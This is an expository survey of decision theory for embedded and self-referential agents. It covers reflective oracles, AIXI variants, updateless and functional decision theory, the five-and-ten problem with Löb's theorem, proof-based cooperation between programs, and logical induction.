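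In game theory, the grain of truth problem is the difficulty of ensuring that each agent considers the other's actual policy possible. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out its best policy given its list. If one agent's policy is missing from the other's list, a designer could add it. But this would change the other agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which might then be missing from the first agent's list. The designer needs lists that already contain the best policies for agents using them.

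Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to do this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability above one half. A program could ask this about itself and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would then be wrong, because the program would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in this borderline case the oracle may give either answer. If AIXI's hypotheses include programs that can consult such an oracle, they include environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

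Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend this approach to agents that don't know which game they are playing.

### Conditioning on an action or on a whole policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, dropped dualism and asked how EDT and CDT should handle a series of actions. In their model, a hidden state, such as an illness or the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, can influence both what the agent does and what it perceives. The agent assigns a nonzero probability to each of its possible future actions.

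To value a plan, the agent needs the probability of each possible next percept *e*. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action. There are three ways to calculate this probability:

- Action-evidential: P(*e* | *h*, *a*), which treats the next action as evidence.
- Policy-evidential: P(*e* | *h*, the whole policy from now on), which also treats planned later actions as evidence.
- Causal: P(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)), where "do" means setting the action from outside and cutting its link to the hidden state.

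Both evidential versions reduce to ordinary EDT when the agent has only one action left to take. If more actions remain, an evidential agent has to decide whether to treat its next action or the kind of agent it is as evidence.

CDT doesn't split in this way. If the agent sets all its later actions from outside as well, the probability of the next percept stays the same. Those actions are cut off from the hidden state, so they provide no evidence about it, and they can't cause a percept that comes before them. A CDT agent in this model does, however, learn about the hidden state from actions it has already taken.

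In one of their examples, the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out 50% confident that the million is there. These are the values in dollars:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
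| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The action-evidential and policy-evidential versions disagree about both plans that involve looking. On the action-evidential version, there is still a 50% chance that the million is there when the agent looks, because looking is not itself evidence about the prediction. On the policy-evidential version, planning to take one box after looking is already strong evidence that the million is there.

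Either kind of evidential agent would change its mind after looking, since it would then know what was in the box and could gain $1,000 by taking both. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would carry out, which rules out looking and then taking one box. Both evidential agents therefore take one box without looking.

Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently if keeping the box shut costs $600,000. Taking one box without looking is then worth $390,000. An action-evidential agent would rather look and take both boxes, which it values at $501,000. A policy-evidential agent values that plan at only $11,000, so it pays the $600,000 and takes one box.

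Everitt and colleagues offer another example in which the two versions choose differently, but it is less convincing. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet cats. Falling ill lowers the agent's utility by 10. Seeing a doctor removes that risk but lowers its utility by 4. Of every 100 agents that skip the doctor, 50 are infected. Forty of these fall ill at once, and the other 10 meet a kitten, which 8 of them pet. All 50 uninfected agents meet a kitten, and 10 pet it.

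An agent could plan to skip the doctor and refuse to pet any kitten. An action-evidential agent expects a 40% chance of falling ill at once under this plan. If it instead meets a kitten and refuses to pet it, its chance of illness is 2 in 42. The plan is worth about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent considers only cases consistent with the plan. These include the 42 agents that refuse to pet a kitten, but it is unclear how to count the 40 that fall ill at once and never meet one. Everitt and colleagues give those 40 a meaningless second action that counts as refusing half the time, so 20 of them count. The plan is then worth −10 × 22/62, or about −3.5, and the agent skips the doctor. But agents that never meet a kitten have not violated the plan. If all 40 count, the plan is worth −10 × 42/82, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

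What the causal version recommends depends on how the modeller represents uncertainty. A modeller can remove the hidden state and treat its effects as chance without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. The evidential values stay the same, but the causal version now leads to the same actions as the action-evidential one. Data about actions and percepts therefore can't determine on their own what a CDT agent should do. The modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues had no general principle for this.

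They judged decision theories by how much utility agents obtain, a standard that a two-boxer would reject. CDT does badly by this standard in Newcomb's problem, and EDT does badly in the parasite problem, so they concluded that neither theory was adequate. They also acknowledged that their agents still don't model themselves as part of the environment. When an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the two choices must logically match, but the causal diagrams they used omit this link.

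### Predicting actions and percepts together

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about and acts on. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way to make AIXI more like an embedded agent, which is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. They call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the whole record of actions and percepts. When joint AIXI acts, the hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, so it treats its actions as evidence, much as an action-evidential agent does.

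Wyeth and Hutter found that Joint AIXI can fail to learn very simple facts because it has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In their example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. For ordinary AIXI, this environment is described by a short program that keeps its weight whatever the agent does. But for some sequences of actions that no program can generate, Joint AIXI never reliably learns that each percept copies the action before it.

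The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, so the proof doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. The predictor gives some probability to the record stopping, because some programs run for ever without printing another digit. A partial remedy is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether this works when the environment involves chance.

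Reflective oracles offer a different solution. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a predictor that faces a sequence in which every second digit repeats the one before, and the other digits follow no computable rule. The predictor's hypotheses may use its own forecasts, and one of them predicts a repeat at every second digit and copies the predictor's forecast everywhere else. This hypothesis can outperform the predictor only on the repeated digits, and there is a limit to how far any hypothesis can get ahead in total. The predictor must therefore learn to expect the repeats. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that involve chance, but the results concern prediction and don't settle how an agent should use the forecasts to choose.

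Another variant, Self-AIXI, chooses its next action by predicting its own future policy. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and argued that it eventually acts as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that their proof relied on unjustified assumptions and suggests a repair in which the agent occasionally acts at random. The repaired agent eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible. Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

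Meulemans and colleagues join these beliefs together. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes both the agent and everything around it. The agent values an action by conditioning on it, as the action-evidential version does. They prefer this to CDT, first, because it allows cooperation between similar agents, such as identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Second, current AI models learn conditional probabilities from data, and it is hard to make them calculate what would happen if something outside the model set an action. A causal decision theorist would reject the first reason, since it assumes that cooperating is right. The second explains why EDT is easier to implement but doesn't show that it is correct.

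AIXI's preference for short programs also gives these agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. Suppose that describing one agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000, so a universe with copies starts out with vastly more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that such an agent's starting beliefs always link its policy to its environment. Experience can weaken the link if the other agents turn out to behave differently.

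They also show that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents' play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. To include the true universe among the hypotheses, they use either reflective oracles or their own related construction, a universal predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can consult.

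These agents are still far from anything a computer could run. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate an agent that uses one and improve the approximation the longer it runs. But nothing indicates when it is good enough to act on. Wyeth and Hutter consider the lack of any limit on computation a serious weakness, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve its own program. Logical induction, introduced in 2016, starts instead from a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove them.

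## Agents that can read their own program, from 2009

AIXI never has to consider what would happen if its own program gave a different output, because its model of the world doesn't contain that program. An embedded agent might have its own source code in memory, which makes it hard to define what comparing two options means. The agent has to consider what would happen if it took each option, but a deterministic program with a given input has only one possible output, just as 6,288 + 1,048 has only one possible sum. If the program returns "take the $10", then the hypothesis that it returns anything else, such as "take the $5", is a contradiction, like "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337".

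EDT's usual formula gives no value to an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. This is a problem for an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its code and its input. Such an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it is certain which act it will perform and can't compare that act's value with the value of any other. A person who is sure that she will take the $10 can still think sensibly about taking the $5, so there ought to be some way to evaluate acts that an agent is certain it won't perform.

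A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had an output different from its actual one. Since 2009, researchers have tried to define these statements, to find a usable substitute, or to show that agents don't need them.

### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, models an agent as an algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. S receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output, Y. Dai treats the world as another program, P, that runs S somewhere inside it. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, it considers a list of such programs.

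The choice of Y affects every place where P runs S on the input X. It also affects every place where P runs a different program that always gives the same output as S, such as an accurate predictor's model of the agent. The agent values each output by

value of Y = Σ P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*),

where *E* is a complete history of how the world programs run, P_Y(*E*) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on input X, and U(*E*) is its utility. To calculate P_Y, the agent needs opinions about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to prove, such as what a predictor's code will return. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply them, and he listed the design of that subroutine as an open problem.

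The formula doesn't rule out possibilities based on what the agent has observed. Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100.

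| Response to heads | Final balance on heads | Final balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, since the $10,000 is no longer available. Dai's agent pays, because it still counts the history in which the coin landed tails. Paying is better as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, so the predictor doesn't have to be very good.

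This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs, before it takes any observation into account. It can still learn in the ordinary sense. In another of Dai's examples, an agent has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of red balls among those remaining, as Bayesian updating would.

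In the first version of Dai's theory, the agent chose an output for one input at a time. Suppose two copies of a program must each return A or B, one receives the input 1 and the other receives 2, and both win a prize if they return different letters. The right letter for each copy depends on what the other returns, so they have no way to coordinate if they choose separately. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent first selects a policy, such as "return A on 1 and B on 2", and then returns the output that the policy assigns to its input.

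*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which a UDT agent benefits from keeping a secret. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But Bob understands how Alice reasons, so if she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high. She would then lose $1 whenever her card was high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. If Alice follows UDT, she therefore hides even a low card.

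UDT requires starting beliefs that cover every situation the agent might meet. Demski and Garrabrant consider this unrealistic for an embedded agent, which is smaller than its world and will sometimes think of possibilities its earlier self never considered. The earlier self didn't know enough to choose a policy for those possibilities.

### The five-and-ten problem

A theorem prover can replace Dai's "mathematical intuition". The agent looks for proofs about what would happen if it took each action, then takes the action with the best provable result. This seems safe, because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

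Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong when an agent that can read its own program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program A and the world is a program U, and each can refer to the other's code.

```
A():
    search for a proof, up to some length, of a statement like
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
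    otherwise:                           return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent receives whatever amount it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to find no reason to prefer the $5 and the agent to take the $10 by default.

The explanation depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P means that P is provable in some standard system of arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove □P → P, it can prove P. The system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that if the system proves P, then P is true.

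Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search will find a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since 5 > 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5 too, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if–then" statement with a false first part counts as true, whatever its second part is. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
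5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It proves "If I take the $10, I get $0" and therefore doesn't take the $10, which makes the statement true. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious. More thinking time doesn't help, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

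They acknowledge that their program makes the failure easy, because finding a proof can only lead it to return 5. An agent that searched proofs from shortest to longest and acted on the first it found would take the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world's code were more complicated, the correct proof would be longer, while the spurious one might not be.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can now assign a conditional probability to what happens if it goes right, but in that case it expects its circuits to be damaged. If it avoids the right path for this reason, it has learned nothing about where that path leads.

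### Taking any action the agent can prove it won't take

The chicken rule is a better-known patch. Before the search above, the agent looks for a proof that it will not return 10, and immediately returns 10 if it finds one. It then does the same for 5.

To see why this works, suppose that the agent could prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The world's code also makes it easy to prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". Together these prove that A() is not 10. The new step would find that proof and return 10, and the proof system could confirm this by tracing the program. It would then have proved both that A() is 10 and that A() is not 10. So if the system is consistent, and the new step allows long enough proofs, the spurious proof can't exist. The agent finds no reason to prefer the $5 and takes the $10.

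In a consistent system, the agent never has to carry out the rule's strange instruction. But the rule prevents the agent from proving anything about which action it will take. For instance, it can't prove that it won't drive off a cliff tomorrow, so it can't make plans that rely on such a proof. Other agents may also treat it differently because of the rule. In a later puzzle called Troll Bridge, an agent of this kind refuses to cross a bridge that would have been safe.

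An agent that works with probabilities can follow a similar rule and take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. It then tries every action occasionally and can learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant explain why those results can mislead it. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that the agent commits only as a rare, unpredictable experiment might not put the interviewer off, so the agent may learn that stealing is worthwhile. If it then makes a habit of stealing, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it. Doing something as an experiment can therefore have different consequences from being an agent that does it regularly.

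### Programs that read each other

The security guard's problem arises because someone else can read the agent's code, but reading each other's code can also help agents cooperate. Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing whether to cooperate (stay silent, in the version with two prisoners) or defect (confess).

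Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites related work by Preston McAfee from 1984 and J. V. Howard from 1988. In the simplest cooperative example, both prisoners submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then stay silent and serve 1 year. A prisoner who submits a different program serves at least 5 years, because her partner's program then confesses.

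This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move. But if the opponent does the same, the simulations nest forever and neither program ever moves. One remedy is for each program to cooperate at random 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, and because the last program cooperates, every program that copies it does too.

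In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) used proofs instead. The work began at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

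Let C₁ be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and C₂ the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. From the two programs' code, □C₂ → C₁ and □C₁ → C₂.
2. Suppose that "C₁ and C₂" is provable. Then C₁ is provable, and so is C₂.
3. By step 1, C₁ and C₂ are both true.
4. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
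5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "C₁ and C₂".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so their code doesn't have to match. One could be written in Python and the other in C. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem. In both cases a statement becomes true because the agents can prove it, but here the statement benefits them.

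If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this to examine whether a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. If a player replaces her FairBot with a program that defects, the other FairBot defects too, so she gains nothing. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, missing the opportunity to defect against it without being punished.

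FairBot as defined above can't run on a real computer, because no program can always tell whether a proof of unlimited length exists. Andrew Critch addressed this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Two such agents cooperate if their limits are high enough, though finding the proof could still take an impractical amount of computation.

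These results don't settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals. A player who follows CDT can submit FairBot, just as a programmer who follows CDT can write a one-boxing program before the predictor examines it. The dispute is about what an agent should do when it is already running and its choice can't affect a copy or a prediction that already exists.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rule for such an agent. Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best results wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory.

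Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 on each, they will display the same number, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. By contrast, if both calculators just happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color. An FDT agent considers changes in everything that subjunctively depends on its decision function, and holds everything else fixed.

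In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

V is utility, P is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what it has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, *x*) is the point in the graph that represents the output of the agent's decision function. The "do" works as in the causal formula that Everitt and colleagues used, except that the agent sets the output of this function rather than its physical act. The authors prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which makes FDT updateless like UDT.

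Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons in exactly the same way:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both players' acts depend on the same function. If the agent sets the function's output to "cooperate", both cooperate and it gets $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if it sets the output to "defect" and both defect. Under FDT it should therefore cooperate. This remains true if a fault makes the twin do the opposite 10% of the time, since cooperating is then worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. Under CDT it should defect, as in the earlier case of two identical programs.

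EDT also favours cooperation here, but it differs from FDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision, so an agent that follows FDT assigns cancer the same probability whether or not it smokes. It should therefore smoke, as should an agent that follows CDT.

FDT differs from both other theories in a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. His predictions are right 99% of the time, and dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, paying gains her nothing under CDT and is merely bad news under EDT, so she refuses. Under FDT she compares the two policies:

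- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

She should pay, even though she is already in the city. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) apply FDT to problems where CDT gives unstable advice. In the numerical version of Death in Damascus used earlier, suppose that Death forecasts the man's choice by working through the man's decision procedure. Staying is then worth 10 and going to Aleppo is worth 2, whatever the man expects to do, so under FDT he stays.

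### The missing definition

FDT's formula relies on the graph G, which shows what would change if the output of the agent's decision function changed. The function has only one output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT with an operator called "true", which would change the agent's probabilities to fit any mathematical statement assumed to be true, but they couldn't define this operator. The version with G avoids it by assuming that the agent already has the graph. They say that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph in general, and that doing so is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

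In the twin example, the graph is easy to draw because both players run the same function. Drawing it is harder if the twin's program is similar but not identical, or if a predictor relies on rough statistics about programs of the same type. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over the twin or predictor should decrease as the resemblance weakens, but they have no rule for how quickly. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the online reference site Arbital, describes two partial methods. One puts mathematical facts into a causal graph by hand, and may not work for anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. The other uses a theorem prover to derive consequences, and gives the wrong answer in some cases.

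Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has worked out its own output has to reason about a statement it knows to be impossible.

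### Two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that such counterfactuals can't be defined satisfactorily, because anyone who reasons for long enough about a contradictory world will reach the contradiction. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then takes action X. It later runs A and confirms that A returns X. Taylor asks what it could mean for the robot to say that it might have taken action Y.

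Taylor's first proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can treat "if I take X, then…" and "if I take Y, then…" as statements about possibilities still open to it. This is roughly what the proof-searching agent does. After acting, the robot knows it took X, and every statement beginning "if I took Y" becomes trivially true.

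This makes it difficult for one agent to judge another's choice. An observer with a faster computer may know what the robot will do before the robot does, and would then have no alternatives to compare. Spurious proofs also remain a problem, since the robot might become certain of its action before taking it.

Taylor's other proposal is policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken action Y, its code would have been some other program B instead of A, and it would have seen B when it looked. The robot was wrong to imagine doing Y while still having code A. The world in which it does Y contains no contradiction, but it has a different history, in which the programmers wrote B.

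On this view, what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including actions it hasn't taken yet. A spurious proof no longer causes trouble, since proving that A returns X doesn't show what would happen to a robot with code B. But a reader's reply to Taylor's post describes a different risk. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem many times and always gets $10 by going left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which someone wrote a program that goes right despite all this experience. Such a world might be unusual in other ways. If the agent expects it to have $100 on the right, it may go right, although it would actually get $5.

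Taylor accepts that these worlds may be strange, but thinks it stranger to imagine that a program which maximises its reward goes right when left is better. She doesn't claim to have worked out the theory, only that it is more likely to succeed than a theory that must make sense of contradictions. The reader's objection shows how much work remains, since a world can be logically consistent and still be a poor guide to what an action will achieve.

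### Objections to FDT as a theory

Schwarz, whose textbook chapter supplied some of the earlier examples, refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. He explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He disagrees with many of FDT's verdicts, and that disagreement later became part of a wider dispute about what a decision theory is for. His more basic complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares had not specified their theory.

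He points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they usually do so to derive a contradiction. For example, anyone who supposes that there is a largest prime number can prove that there is a larger one. If FDT's suppositions work in this way, any conclusion follows from them. Supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing, for instance, would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

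The alternative is to stop some of these consequences from following, but then the agent's probabilities no longer obey the usual rules. Presumably the agent remains certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes that its function has a different output. But basic arithmetic implies that the function doesn't have that output, so the agent is certain of some statements but not of what they imply, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires the probabilities to obey the usual rules.

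Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines FDT recommending a different act in one problem should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If not, FDT might favour an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

He shows how far these suppositions reach with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 10 and a happy life 100, and that his father's choice matches FDT's recommendation 95% of the time. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if FDT recommends having children, and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it recommends not having them, because he would then probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends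 that he have children and be miserable, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this verdict, since it follows the same reasoning as paying the driver after reaching the city. But Schwarz doesn't see why they need an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". This supposition is possible, since agents of that kind could exist, even if they don't follow FDT. His suggestion resembles Taylor's policy-dependent source code, and it leaves the agent with the similar task of working out what else would be different if it were that kind of agent.

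## Agents uncertain about their own computations, from 2016

Dai's updateless theory did not specify how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't had time to prove. Some of these facts are about the agent itself. For example, an agent can have its own source code in memory and still be unable to determine what it will return until it finishes running.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything it follows from. An agent that obeys those laws and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit, even if it has not calculated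 the digit.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors, all then at MIRI, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence in a formal language has shares worth $1 each if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30% today, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

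A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. The value of its shares depends on which unproved sentences are true, so its holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values that fits the proofs found so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. "Efficient" means that the trader's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

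Suppose the market keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for large *n*. A trader could sell one share for each new digit, waiting for earlier sales to settle so it never has much at risk. It would collect 20 cents each time and pay $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents. Its winnings would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep that price. The price has to approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits.

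Traders also force the prices of related sentences to be consistent. If a program returns one number, "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" can't both be true. When both shares cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and owe at most $1. A logical inductor that prices many such pairs therefore learns to keep their total at or below about $1, even before it can run the programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why the price of any single sentence must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

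This criterion weakens an older one. Philosophers have long argued that a rational person's probabilities should not expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Only a logically omniscient person can meet that standard, because a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a mathematical fact that he knows. A logical inductor has to withstand only bookmakers with limited computing time, and only in the long run.

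Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such prices. The proof requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would trade at every price, but if its orders change gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

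The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

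### An untested belief about the $10

A designer can add a decision rule to a logical inductor. On day *n*, the agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E*ₙ*(U*ₙ* | A*ₙ* = *a*),

where A*ₙ* is the agent's own action, U*ₙ* is its utility, and E*ₙ* is the expectation given by that day's prices. This is EDT with market prices as the probabilities. Because the agent hasn't finished calculating its action, it usually gives both options some probability and can compare them.

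In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that this agent can still take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill, day after day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The market refunds a conditional bet like these if its condition turns out to be false. The agent takes the $5, so the market settles the trader's accurate bet and refunds its absurd one. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

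In the proof-based version of this problem, the agent took the $5 because of a spurious proof. Here there is no proof, and the agent never learns what would happen if it took the $10. A reply to Garrabrant's post points out that the example is easy to repair, because the agent could prove that taking the $10 yields $10 and the market could be required to respect proofs. But logical induction is meant for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

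### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, whatever it believes. If it takes the $10 on 1% of days, the rich trader's bet will sometimes settle, and the trader will lose its money. The agent then learns to take the $10 on nearly all other days.

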